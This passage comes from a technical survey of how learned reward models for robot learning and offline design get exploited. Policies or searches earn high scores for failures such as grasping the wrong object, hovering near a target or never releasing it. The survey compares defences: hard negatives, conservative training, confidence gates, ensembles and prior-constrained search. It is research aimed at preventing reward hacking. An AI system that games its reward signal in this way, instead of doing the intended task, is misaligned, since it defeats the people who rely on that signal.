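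Exploitation also rose when the team removed SOLE-R1's general training data on spatial relations and changes between images, so the failures weren't the only source of its resistance. Removing the written explanations instead made the scores flatter and noisier, so policies learned less.

Random actions rarely produce a coherent mistake. A robot that moves at random for a second may miss the red cup, but it will almost never pick up the blue one and set it down in the right place.

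### One video, several instructions

A wrong-object failure is a success at a different task, so changing the instruction turns a successful video into a negative example. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues paired a video with the instruction from another recording and set the progress label to zero. Such pairs are often easy to reject because the two recordings may show different rooms and objects. This fits the earlier finding that Robometer rejected "pick up the cup" for a drawer video but confused two drawers.

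Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), who developed RoboReward, paired each video with new instructions. A vision-language model describes the recording, a language model proposes tasks at which the same actions would fail or only partly succeed, and a final check discards inconsistent examples. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets the lowest grade, 1, if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". If the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the video counts as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper. The team also cut successful videos short at set points and graded what the robot had achieved by then.

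Lee and colleagues tested these additions offline on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The table gives the smaller RoboReward model's average error in grade points. They trained all three versions on RoboArena, a collection of robot policy evaluations with natural successes and failures from one type of robot.

| Training data | All test examples | RoboArena examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
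| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The synthetic examples greatly reduced the overall error but made no real difference to the error on RoboArena's natural failures. Part of the overall improvement is probably due to the test containing changed instructions and shortened videos made by the same procedure as the synthetic examples. RoboArena's recordings already covered the natural failures in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well synthetic examples would work for a model trained on no natural failures.

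Lee and colleagues didn't train policies against the reduced versions, so the evidence for changing instructions comes only from offline tests. When the full 8B model supplied the reward, a real robot's success rate rose from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another, compared with 75% and 90% when a person supplied it.

The Robometer paper reports that when the smaller RoboReward model was used to train a real robot, it often gave the highest grade to the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. The training procedure treated that grade as success, so it ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The policy reached 55% success, compared with 85% when trained with the Robometer model, a difference of 6 trials in 20. The two models differ in training data and outputs, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. The Robometer model made the same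 kind of grading error on the drawer task.

Partial credit may add to the problem. A grade of 3 fairly describes putting the right object in the wrong place, but if a weak policy's executions average 2, a 3 is enough for weak optimization to make that failure more common. Choosing the grade is difficult because partial credit also helps policies learn. Lee and colleagues found that, on three simulated tasks, policies trained with a learned progress grade did almost as well as those trained with the true reward, and much better than those trained with a learned success-or-failure label.

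### Learning from real failures

*Motus2* (2026), which describes a model for robot hands, gives every segment of a failed recording a negative progress label. This is simple, but a robot may reach for a cup correctly and fail only when it lets go. The reach then gets a negative label in this recording and a positive one in a successful recording, although the two reaches may look the same.

Robometer's comparisons avoid that contradiction by labeling only the pair, marking the success as better than the failure for the same instruction. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. Trained on RoboReward's data, this method reached a τ of 0.55 in the offline ranking test, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. Trained on Robometer's larger dataset, it reached 0.64. Random pairs can still be too easy. On the drawer task, a model could order most of them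 correctly without checking which drawer opened.

The most detailed approach is to label progress throughout each attempt, including lost progress. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HELP* for VLAC-Cut, a model that divides recordings into useful and harmful segments. They deliberately recorded missed grasps, drops, wrong objects, poor placements and recoveries, and combined these recordings with public datasets. The combined data has 375,172 progress labels, which are negative when the robot leaves the scene worse than it was at the start. They also built examples of regression and recovery from pairs of labeled moments to discourage the model from treating later frames as better.

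In an offline test on 3,515 recordings, Zhai and colleagues measured how well each model's scores identified real losses of progress. VLAC-Cut's average precision was 39.5%, compared with 22.0% for the best general-purpose model, 15.0% for RoboReward and 11.5% for Robometer. VLAC-Cut had an advantage because the test recordings came from the same annotated collection as its training data. In Liang and Lin's survey, which used other recordings, VLAC-Cut again detected losses of progress best among the specialized models with one camera view. But it gave false credit to at least half of the failures in which the robot missed the required effect or broke a constraint, so training it to detect setbacks did not make it reliable at checking whether the robot had followed the instruction.

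Zhai and colleagues used VLAC-Cut to choose which parts of recordings a robot should imitate. Success rates rose 1.5 to 3 times as much as with human corrections alone. But they didn't train a policy to raise VLAC-Cut's score, so the result doesn't show whether the model resists exploitation.

### Harmless changes and real failures

A model that has seen many failures may start to treat anything unusual as one. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by editing successful recordings in two ways. Some edits create failures: the robot handles the wrong object, closes its gripper on nothing or doesn't let go, or a different object replaces the target. Other edits are harmless and only change the background, add an irrelevant object, recolor something other than the target, or hide part of the scene. Because the harmless examples are edited too, signs of editing alone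 don't indicate failure.

A frame halfway through a successful attempt has a progress label of 0.5. A harmless edit leaves the label at 0.5, while an edit that creates a failure changes it to −0.5. A wrong-object failure looks most like a success near the end, so its label there is close to −1.

The model compares two moments and predicts the change as a percentage of the available range. A drop from 0.5 to −0.5 covers 1.0 of the 1.5 units between 0.5 and the lowest possible value, so its label is −67. A recovery from −0.5 to 0.5 gets +67. If only the background differs, the label is 0, which teaches the model to ignore the background.

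The policy experiments varied whether the reward model had trained on edited examples and whether it also received earlier frames of the current attempt.

| Reward model | Success on three simulated tasks | Successful insertions by a real robot, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.2% | 46 |
| Earlier frames | 75.1% | 67 |
| Edited examples | 80.6% | 50 |
| Both | 86.8% | 71 |

In simulation, the edited examples helped more than the earlier frames. On the real robot, they added only four insertions, with or without the earlier frames. That task required inserting the same block four times, so similar images appeared at different stages. The images lacked the evidence needed to tell those stages apart, and more negative examples can't supply it.

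These policies also received a ground-truth reward for completing the task or each insertion. Policies trained with that reward alone reached 85.8% in simulation after more than three times as much training, and 48 insertions on the real robot after 1.5 times as many attempts. The learned score can therefore speed up training, but the experiments don't test whether a policy would exploit it if it were the only reward.

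The offline results suggest that harmless variation is still difficult for the new model. Without earlier frames as context, its predicted order of progress correlated with the true order at 0.985 on edited failures and 0.906 on harmless edits. An older model scored 0.951 on the failures and 0.939 on the harmless edits. Adding context frames raised the new model's correlation on harmless edits to 0.958, but in this test those frames came from the matching successful recording, which a robot wouldn't have during training.

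### Failures nobody thought of

All the deliberately made examples depend on someone anticipating what can go wrong. Xu and colleagues thought to include a gripper that doesn't let go, but a policy in training can fail in ways they didn't think of.

Training on varied failures may teach a reward model distinctions that carry over to new failures. The simulated deviations in SOLE-R1's training data came from one simulator, yet the model resisted exploitation better than general-purpose models did in four other simulators and on a real robot. Policies also solved more new tasks when SOLE-R1's training covered more kinds of task. But VLAC-Cut's false credit shows that this carryover has limits.

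Another approach is to collect failures from policies, which make mistakes nobody planned. The drawer study's small success classifier, for example, learned from labeled policy executions and didn't increase wrong-object failures. But RoboReward's experiment shows that natural failures from one type of robot don't prepare a model for many others. Recordings of the initial policy also can't include behavior the policy learns later.

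Zhang and colleagues avoid negative examples altogether in *Dream2Reward*. From successful demonstrations, their model learns to predict how the scene's internal representation should change over the next few frames. It then compares this prediction with what happened. If *a* is the cosine of the angle between the two changes and *m* measures how well their sizes agree, from 0 to 1, the score is

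*a* × *m* − 0.3 × (1 − *m*),

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A movement in the right direction but half as large as predicted has *m* = 0.5 and scores 0.35. A movement of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1, and standing still scores about −0.3, so hovering beside the target doesn't pay. Zhang and colleagues report less exploitation in policy learning with this reward. The method needs no list of failures, but it may penalize a sound way of doing the task that the demonstrations don't contain. Its prediction can also be wrong, for example about which of two cups the robot should approach.

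### Building hard negatives for one task

A *hard negative* is a failed example that looks much like a success. Suppose the instruction is "place the red cup on the plate", a blue cup and a bowl are also on the table, and the initial policy sometimes takes the blue cup.

A developer could record 40 placements of the red cup and 40 of the blue cup, swapping the cups' starting positions in half of each set. The developer would then add each video to the training data twice, once with each instruction.

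| Video | "Place the red cup on the plate" | "Place the blue cup on the plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Red cup placed on the plate | Success | Failure |
| Blue cup placed on the plate | Failure | Success |

This gives 160 examples, half of them successes. The video, the instruction and the cup's starting position don't predict the label on their own, so the model has to match the cup to the instruction. If the developer had changed the instructions only for the red-cup videos, the word "blue" would always have meant failure, and the model could have ignored the video.

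Other recordings cover failures that a change of instruction can't produce:

| Recording | How to obtain it | Label for the red-cup instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper makes the whole movement without the cup | Steer the robot by hand | Failure |
| The gripper holds the cup over the plate | Cut a success just before release | Unfinished |
| The cup stands beside the plate | Steer the robot by hand | Near-miss |
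| The red cup goes into the bowl | Record it, and also use it as a success for the bowl instruction | Failure |
| The arm knocks the cup off the plate | Continue recording after a success | Progress rises, then falls |
| The table has a new cloth or an extra spoon | Repeat both successes and failures | Same as without the change |

The new cloth and the spoon have to appear in failures as well as successes, or they would become clues to success. The developer also has to choose a grade for the clip of the cup held over the plate. A high grade guides the policy toward the plate, but if the policy receives the score at every time step, it can accumulate a high total by never letting go. The developer can avoid assigning the clip a number directly by using it only in comparisons, ranked below a clip of a released cup.

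After retraining, the developer can repeat the check on the initial policy's executions. Suppose 20% are successes with a mean score of 0.70, 15% place the blue cup, and the other 65% average 0.15. If blue-cup placements can replace any other outcome and have a mean score of *w*, weak optimization makes them rarer when

*w* < 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.15*w* + 0.65 × 0.15,

which means when *w* is below about 0.28. The hard negatives don't have to bring every blue-cup score down to zero to pass this check. Stronger optimization could still favor a few blue-cup placements that score near 1.

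## Training the reward model to score unfamiliar inputs low

Hard negatives teach a reward model about failures that someone anticipated. *Conservative* training, which needs no list of failures, makes the surrogate score inputs low where the training data give little support, so a search has less to gain by leaving the data. It mainly targets extrapolation error, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from design tasks.

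### Mining the inputs a surrogate overrates

The conservative objective models of Trabucco and colleagues get their negative examples from the surrogate itself. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take designs from the data and climb the current surrogate from each one by gradient ascent. The climb tends to end at a design the surrogate overrates.
2. Lower the surrogate's predictions for these mined designs.
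3. Raise its predictions for the designs in the data, while still fitting their measurements.

Write *f* for the surrogate, D for the data and μ for the distribution of mined designs. Training minimizes

½ · average over D of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + α · (average of *f* over μ − average of *f* over D).

The first term of the training loss is squared error. The second lowers the surrogate's scores for mined designs and raises its scores for real ones. If it only lowered scores, the surrogate would tend to underestimate every design, including those in the data. Nobody measures the mined designs, so the method lowers the scores of good ones along with bad ones.

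The weight α is hard to choose. If it is too small, the overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data at all. The right value also depends on the scale of the measurements, and a designer can't tune it without making new ones. Trabucco and colleagues therefore minimize the squared error subject to a constraint,

average of *f* over μ − average of *f* over D ≤ τ.

Training adjusts α automatically to meet this limit. Because the method rescales all measurements to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same τ can work for many tasks. The method uses a τ of 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. Within the range tested, a larger τ gave steadier searches, which is surprising because a larger τ permits more overestimation.

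The final search starts from the best design in the data and takes 50 steps, the same number as the mining. A longer search could reach designs for which training never lowered the predictions.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose the true value of a design *x* is *x*(2 − *x*), which peaks at 1 when *x* = 1 and falls to 0 at *x* = 2. The data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate is a straight line through the origin, *f*(*x*) = *wx*. We fix the mined point at *x* = 2 to keep the arithmetic short.

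Over the data, *x*² averages 1/3, *x* times the true value averages 5/12, and *x* averages 1/2. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

*w*/3 − 5/12 + α(2 − 1/2) = 0, so *w* = 1.25 − 4.5α.

With α = 0, the surrogate predicts 2.5 at *x* = 2, where the true value is 0. Removing that overestimate takes an α of about 0.28, but the model is so rigid that this also makes *w* zero, so it predicts 0 for every design and can no longer distinguish between them. With any smaller α, the line still slopes upward and the search still goes to *x* = 2.

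A more flexible surrogate, whose line can bend where the data end, does better: *f*(*x*) = *wx* + *v* · max(0, *x* − 1). The data put no limits on *v*, so *w* stays at 1.25. With a fixed α, the loss would have no minimum, because making *v* more negative would always reduce it. The constraint avoids this. With τ = 0.5, it requires 1.875 + *v* ≤ 0.5, so *v* can be −1.375. The surrogate then slopes slightly downward beyond *x* = 1, and the search stops at the true best design.

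That success is partly luck, because the true peak lies at the edge of the data. If the true value were *x*(3 − *x*), which peaks at 1.5, the same procedure would still stop the search at 1.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the surrogate's average prediction for mined designs is no higher than their average true value. The proof makes several assumptions:

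- The true function has a maximum steepness, and the surrogate can be sufficiently steeper.
- The network behaves during training as if its output were linear in its weights, an approximation called the neural tangent kernel.
- Mining includes some random noise, so it has some chance of producing any design.

The bound holds on average for the final design the search returns, with an extra allowance that depends on how far that design is from the mined ones.

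Under this guarantee, one mined design can still score too high if others score too low. In practice, training also chooses α to satisfy τ, so α may be smaller than the proof requires. The bent line above satisfied its constraint but still predicted 1.125 at *x* = 2, where the true value is 0.

The proof also shows that each training step lowers the prediction for a design in proportion to its similarity to the mined designs, and raises it in proportion to its similarity to the data. Two designs are similar here if a change to the weights that alters one prediction also alters the other. If the network barely distinguishes two inputs, training therefore can't lower one score much while keeping the other high, which matters for wrong-object failures.

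### Results on design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues compared their method with gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate and on an *ensemble* of separately trained surrogates. With the ensemble, they maximized either the average prediction or the lowest one. Maximizing the lowest is also conservative, because a design then scores well only if every surrogate predicts a high score for it.

Each method proposed 128 designs per task. The table gives the normalized ground-truth score of the median design, averaged over eight runs.

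| Task | Best in data | One surrogate | Ensemble average | Ensemble minimum | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (body of a four-legged robot) | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty (body of another four-legged robot) | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopper (5,126 weights of a robot controller) | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
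| DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| DNA sequence of 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.608 |

Conservative training helped a great deal on the three robot tasks. The ordinary surrogate did better than the conservatively trained one on superconductors and short DNA sequences, and almost as well on long DNA sequences. On a seventh task, designing a fluorescent protein, the best designs from all these methods scored 0.864.

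Design papers usually emphasize the best of the 128 proposals. By that measure, the conservative model averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks, against 0.852 for the ensemble average, 0.829 for the ensemble minimum and 0.750 for a single surrogate. Roughly half of its lead over the ensemble average comes from Hopper, where its best design scored about 1.3 times as high as the ensemble average's. But the median is a better guide for policy training, because the whole distribution matters there. The conservative model's median Hopper design was far worse than the best one already in the data.

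The conservative model was also less sensitive to the length of the search. An ordinary surrogate could do well with a carefully chosen number of steps, but its designs soon got worse after that, while the conservative model's designs stayed good. This helps prevent over-optimization because a designer without ground truth can't tell when to stop.

### Other ways to make a surrogate cautious

Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, ask how easily a model could have fitted any other answer. For a new design *x*, they take each possible value *y* in turn, add the pair (*x*, *y*) to the data and train a model on the result. Each model gives a probability to the value it trained on, and dividing by the sum of these probabilities gives

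p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y* | *x*, model trained with *y*) / sum over *y*′ of p(*y*′ | *x*, model trained with *y*′).

Suppose the possible values are 0, 0.5 and 1, with one model for each. Near good designs in the data, a model can't easily fit a value of 0, so the three models might give their assigned values probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Dividing each probability by their sum gives an average prediction of 0.83. Far from the data, every model can fit its assigned value, so the probabilities might all be 0.9, and the average prediction would be 0.5. An ordinary network might return 0.95 in both places.

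Because training a model for every value and every design would take too long, Fu and Levine sort the values into 20 or 40 bins, keep one model per bin, and update the models a little at each step of the search. They report results competitive with other methods and show that an ensemble can be confident and wrong where data are scarce.

An unfamiliar design gets a score near the middle of the range, which may not be low. Robometer's scores for the initial policy in the drawer task averaged 0.32, so an unfamiliar execution scored at 0.5 would be well above average, and weak optimization would make such executions more common. A reward model built this way would need a more cautious summary of its predicted distribution than the mean, such as a low percentile. The method allows this because the search can optimize other functions of the distribution.

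Robust model adaptation, introduced by Kim and colleagues in *RoMA* (2021), tries to remove the narrow false peaks that a search might climb. Before the search, it repeatedly finds the small change to the surrogate network's weights that increases the error most, then trains the network to do well despite that change. During the search, it keeps adjusting the surrogate so that predictions vary smoothly around the current design. *RoMA* reports an average score of 1.705, only slightly above the next-best method's 1.687.

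Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, also add random noise to the weights. They measure the probability that the noise shifts the average prediction by more than a set amount, and add a penalty on this probability to existing training methods. They report consistent improvements. They also point out that correcting a surrogate helps little in regions the search rarely visits. However, their measure averages predictions over the dataset, so it controls sensitivity directly on that data and only indirectly elsewhere.

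### A comparison of 25 methods

In 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five design tasks. The table gives each method's best score among 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight runs, and its mean rank among all 25.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
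| Ensemble average | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.985 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
| Ensemble minimum | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 11.6 |
| Conservative model | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Robust model adaptation | 0.430 | 0.767 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 20.1 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

The conservative model now ranks in the middle, with a mean rank only slightly better than that of plain gradient ascent. Its results varied widely by task. It more than tripled the score on Ant and clearly improved D'Kitty, but did slightly worse than the ordinary surrogate on the other three tasks. Robust model adaptation ranked close to the bottom, despite its narrow lead in the original paper. Normalized maximum likelihood wasn't among the 25 methods.

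Qian and colleagues took most of the results for older methods from an earlier paper, and the benchmark has flaws that a later section describes, so small differences in rank mean little. The results for Ant are harder to dismiss, because Trabucco and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments. Without ground truth, though, a designer can't tell beforehand whether a task is more like Ant or more like the superconductor task, and so can't tell whether the ordinary surrogate is already good enough.

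### Withholding reward when a match is uncertain

A simpler form of caution for visual rewards is to give no credit unless the reward model is confident. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward model built around a single successful demonstration of the task.

The network compares two clips of five frames each and returns a score for how well they match. It learned from ordinary videos that clips from the same part of a video belong together. The negatives were clips from elsewhere in the video, clips from other videos and reversed clips. For a new task, the method cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and labels each with its position, from 0 to 1. As the robot works, the method finds the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's last few frames.

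The match then has to pass a *confidence gate*. Each demonstration clip has its own threshold, based on how strongly clips of the demonstration match one another. If the match is below the threshold, the progress estimate does not change. The robot receives a reward of 1 only when a confident match puts it further along than before, and 0 otherwise. Hovering beside an object earns no further reward, because the robot was already rewarded for getting that far.

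Yang and colleagues added up the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. The failure's total was half the success's with the gate and almost 1.9 times the success's without it. With Robometer's rewards, added up the same way, the failure's total was 88% of the success's. One pair of attempts is weak evidence, but policies on two simulated tasks also learned less well without the gate. They also learned less well when the gate was too strict, because it blocked useful rewards.

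On a real two-armed robot, the team trained a policy with different rewards and counted successes in 30 trials after 90 training episodes.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM did best on all four tasks, by a wide margin on the last two. These results don't isolate the effect of the gate, since the reward models also differ in other ways. In the simulated experiments, every policy also received a true success signal, which limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the learned reward.

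The gate measures visual resemblance to the demonstration, so it can reject a sound method that looks different. It can also accept the wrong object. RARM doesn't use an instruction, and its training varied the colors of each clip independently so that lighting would matter less. If the demonstration shows a red cup being moved onto a plate, a blue cup moved the same way might match it with high confidence. Yang and colleagues don't report this test, but it would be simple to run.

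### Confidence that comes from the score itself

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to confidence. Its model scores a pair of camera images against an instruction. The model learned from simulated tasks with known rewards by predicting which of two moments had the higher reward. A larger gap between the two moments' scores means a higher probability that the model has ordered them correctly.

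On new recordings of its training tasks, these probabilities were accurate, off by an average of 4.3 percentage points after the simplest correction and 0.1 after a more flexible one. When the model had trained only on opening a drawer and was tested on closing one, the share of pairs it ordered correctly fell from 93% to 51%. Krack and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the new task's ground-truth reward, which is almost always zero in random attempts. They don't report how accurate the probabilities were on this task.

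A confidence estimate that depends only on the gap between two scores gives little protection against extrapolation errors. If an unfamiliar image gets a greatly inflated score, the estimated confidence that it is better than the alternatives will also be high. This can happen even when the model is well calibrated on familiar tasks.

Krack and colleagues used *potential-based shaping* instead of withholding rewards based on the confidence estimate. Their policies received a true success signal plus γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*), where φ(*s*) and φ(*s*′) are the model's scores before and after a step and γ is slightly below 1. A rise in the score brings a bonus and a later fall takes it back, so a policy gains little by moving back and forth. If φ depends only on the true state, the shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A camera image shows only part of the state, so the proof doesn't strictly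 apply here, but the success signal still defines the goal. Where a success signal is available, shaping may be safer than making the learned score more conservative.

### Ensembles with shared errors

If the reward models in an ensemble give an execution very different scores, the optimizer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the spread. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead shrinks an action's estimated value as disagreement grows, both among the models and among simulated human annotators. This works only for positive values. Preference scores can be negative, and shrinking a negative score toward zero raises it, so disagreement would make an execution look better.

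All these methods depend on the ensemble members making different errors. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation σ and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five members reduces the error only to 0.92σ. The typical spread between members is about 0.45σ, so disagreement understates the error by more than half. Adding members barely helps, because the error they share remains.

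In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion into a big pot left the onion on the table and placed an egg on the pot instead, which deserved the lowest grade, 1. Two sizes of RoboReward gave it 4 and 5, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, both gave it 5. Taking the lowest of the four grades would still give 4, and their close agreement would look like confidence. *TrustRoboReward* chose this example to show an advantage of its own model, so the example doesn't indicate how common such agreement is.

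In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures scored above the overall mean by an average of 0.29 on Robometer and 0.16 on RoboReward-8B, although the two models come from different teams. Averaging the two models' scores would still leave these failures about 0.23 above the mean, so weak optimization would still make them more common. The same is true of an ensemble of any size if every member, on average, scores the failure above its overall mean.

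### Could mining work for video?

None of the video reward models described so far was trained on negative examples found by optimizing against its own score, though a less prominent model may have been. The closest example may be PROGRESSOR, a 2025 reward model that Yang and colleagues cite for "push-back" refinement. They describe this refinement as reducing overconfident rewards, usually with task-related videos or new attempts by the policy.

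One obstacle is choosing where to search. The largest of the design tasks above has 5,126 numbers to adjust, while the two images that *Rewarding DINO* takes as input contain about 1.6 million. Gradient ascent on pixels would probably find noise patterns that no camera will record. Training the model to score those images low might not change its score for an image of a misplaced cup.

Kim and colleagues note that designers often search the compressed *latent space* of a generative model instead, because it better captures what a design means. Searching a video generator's latent space would give more natural clips, but some might show motions that no robot could make. For a robot in simulation, it may be better to search over the random noise from which a diffusion policy builds its movements, because every mined video would then show something the policy can do. Luo and colleagues' restricted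 training was a small search of this kind. It chose among 24 noise sequences, but to optimize the policy rather than to correct the reward model.

Mining also lowers scores whether or not they are wrong. The executions a search finds will include real successes, especially if the reward model is fairly good, and training would lower their scores too. In the original method, the measured designs counteract this. A general-purpose reward model may have no labelled successes from the policy's own scene, in which case little would keep the scores of real successes high.

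The limit τ would also need a new value. A limit of 0.5 lets the scores of mined inputs average up to half a standard deviation above the data's average. That limit can be strict enough to stop a design search, as in the worked example. But under a KL penalty, weak optimization favors any outcome that scores above the executions it can replace. So if the training data resemble the policy's executions, τ would have to be zero or negative to keep mined failures from becoming more common.

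The last obstacle is the amount of computation these methods require. Trabucco and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, which is small enough to make 50 steps of ascent per training example practical. The same procedure would multiply the work of training a large video model by roughly 50, and normalized maximum likelihood would need 20 to 40 copies of the model. Developers could reduce the work by freezing most of the network and training only a small final part, as Krack and colleagues did. An ensemble of such final parts would also take little computation, but its members would share any errors from the frozen part.

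### Why caution leaves misranking in place

Even if mining worked well on video, it wouldn't have fixed the drawer problem. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts before any optimization, so the optimizer could find executions that Robometer overrated without moving far from that policy. If a developer treats the policy's ordinary executions as familiar, a conservative reward model won't penalize these failures for being unfamiliar. If the developer instead treats them all as equally unfamiliar and the model lowers every score by the same amount, nothing changes, because only the differences between scores matter.

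Suppose the correction is more selective and lowers scores only for executions that open some drawer. Robometer barely distinguishes the two drawers, so assume that the correction lowers successes and wrong-object failures equally. Their mean scores start at 0.64 and 0.61, and other failures stay at 0.18. Weak optimization stops favoring wrong-object failures only once their mean score falls below the overall mean, which also falls as the correction grows. The initial policy produces 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures, so the two means become equal when the correction reaches about 0.42. By then successes average only 0.22, against 0.18 for other failures, and the policy has almost nothing left to learn from. The straight-line surrogate failed in the same way, because it couldn't lower the bad point without lowering the good ones.

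The reward model needs information that separates the two drawers, such as the re-rendered frames of Luo and colleagues provide.

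## Keeping the optimizer near examples the reward model knows

A developer can also leave the reward model's scores unchanged and restrict where the optimizer searches. Designers usually keep the search near the surrogate's training data, while a KL penalty keeps it near the initial model, so the two restrictions protect against different errors.

### Conditioning on success instead of maximizing the score

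Brookes and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, first fit a generative model to the designs the surrogate trained on. This model, the *prior*, assigns a density *p*₀(*x*) to any design *x*, high for designs like the training examples and low for others. The surrogate returns a distribution over values, which gives P(S | *x*), the probability that a design meets a target S, such as fluorescence above some threshold. Instead of looking for the highest prediction, the method samples designs in proportion to

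*p*₀(*x*) × P(S | *x*).

By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of designs from the prior that meet the target. Suppose one design has a prior density of 10⁻² and a predicted success probability of 0.6, while another has 10⁻⁶ and 0.99. Maximizing the prediction selects the second. Conditioning multiplies each prediction by the prior density, which gives 6 × 10⁻³ and about 10⁻⁶, so it favors the first by about 6,000 to 1. Because a probability can't exceed 1, overrating the second design can't make up for its low density.

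An ambitious target is so rare under the prior that sampling from it directly would almost never produce a success. The method therefore raises the target gradually:

1. Draw designs from a search model, which starts as a copy of the prior.
2. Set a temporary threshold at a chosen percentile of the surrogate's predictions for these designs.
3. Give each design the weight (*p*₀(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × P(value above the threshold | *x*), where *q* is the search model's current density.
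4. Refit the search model to the weighted designs and repeat.

The ratio *p*₀/*q* keeps the search close to the prior. If the search model produces a design 100 times as often as the prior would, the ratio cuts that design's weight by a factor of 100. Without the ratio, every round would apply the surrogate's preference again. In the example, with a fixed threshold and perfect refitting, the first design's advantage would shrink by a factor of 1.65 per round, and the second would overtake it in round 19. With the ratio, the odds stay at 6,000 to 1. Reward-weighted regression has no such ratio, so the surrogate's preference compounds over repeated rounds.

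The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, except that exp(*r*(*x*)/β) replaces P(S | *x*) and the initial policy's density replaces the density describing the surrogate's training data.

### A test on fluorescent proteins

Brookes and Listgarten tested the method on variants of a fluorescent protein. They fitted a statistical model to about 34,000 laboratory measurements and used its predictions as the ground truth for new sequences. They then trained three surrogates, a single network and ensembles of 5 and 20 networks, on only 5,000 sequences, all from the dimmest fifth. All three were severely biased on the brighter proteins, so a larger ensemble didn't solve the problem.

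Eight search methods each had a budget of 10,000 sequences or search steps. Conditioning reached the highest true fluorescence, and its sequences with higher predictions were in fact brighter. Three methods without a prior, including a version of conditioning without the ratio, drifted to sequences with high predictions and low true values. These results are evidence that the method helps against one kind of surrogate error, but nobody made the proteins, and the simulated ground truth was probably smoother than a real one.

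Applying this to Robometer would require a probability density over the million recordings it learned from. Densities are also hard to get for video generators, because most are diffusion models, which generate a video by removing noise in steps and don't directly give the probability of the finished video. Developers therefore tend to use the pretrained generator, which they already have, as the prior.

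### Two penalties for two problems

A prior can describe either where the surrogate is accurate or which designs are realistic, as Brookes and Listgarten point out, and these can be different regions. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, handle them separately. Their method, BRAID, starts with a diffusion model pretrained on many valid designs and a separate set of measured designs. It fits a surrogate *r̂* to the measurements, subtracts an uncertainty penalty *g*, and tunes the generator under a KL penalty of weight α. The optimum is

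*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*_pre(*x*) exp((*r̂*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))/α),

where *p*_pre is the pretrained generator's density. One version of BRAID calculates *g* from the surrogate's last layer, using a formula that gives a larger value where the measured designs constrain the prediction less. The other version uses the lowest prediction of an ensemble trained on resampled data.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the pretrained generator is equally likely to produce two designs, which score 0.9 and 0.7. Without the uncertainty penalty, the tuned generator is exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, times as likely to produce the first as the second. If the uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.1, the penalized scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the second becomes 7.4 times as likely as the first.

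Neither penalty can replace the other. If a generator learned from photographs and paintings but the surrogate learned only from rated photographs, the KL penalty permits paintings, since the pretrained generator often makes them, but the surrogate's scores for them may be wrong. The uncertainty penalty addresses that problem. It is less reliable for excluding pixel patterns that aren't recognizable images, because it doesn't use what the generator learned about valid images. The KL penalty penalizes those patterns directly.

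Uehara and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret. Pick any other distribution of designs as a comparator. The tuned generator's true reward, after the KL cost, falls short of the comparator's by at most

2 × √*C* × (root-mean-square uncertainty on the measured data),

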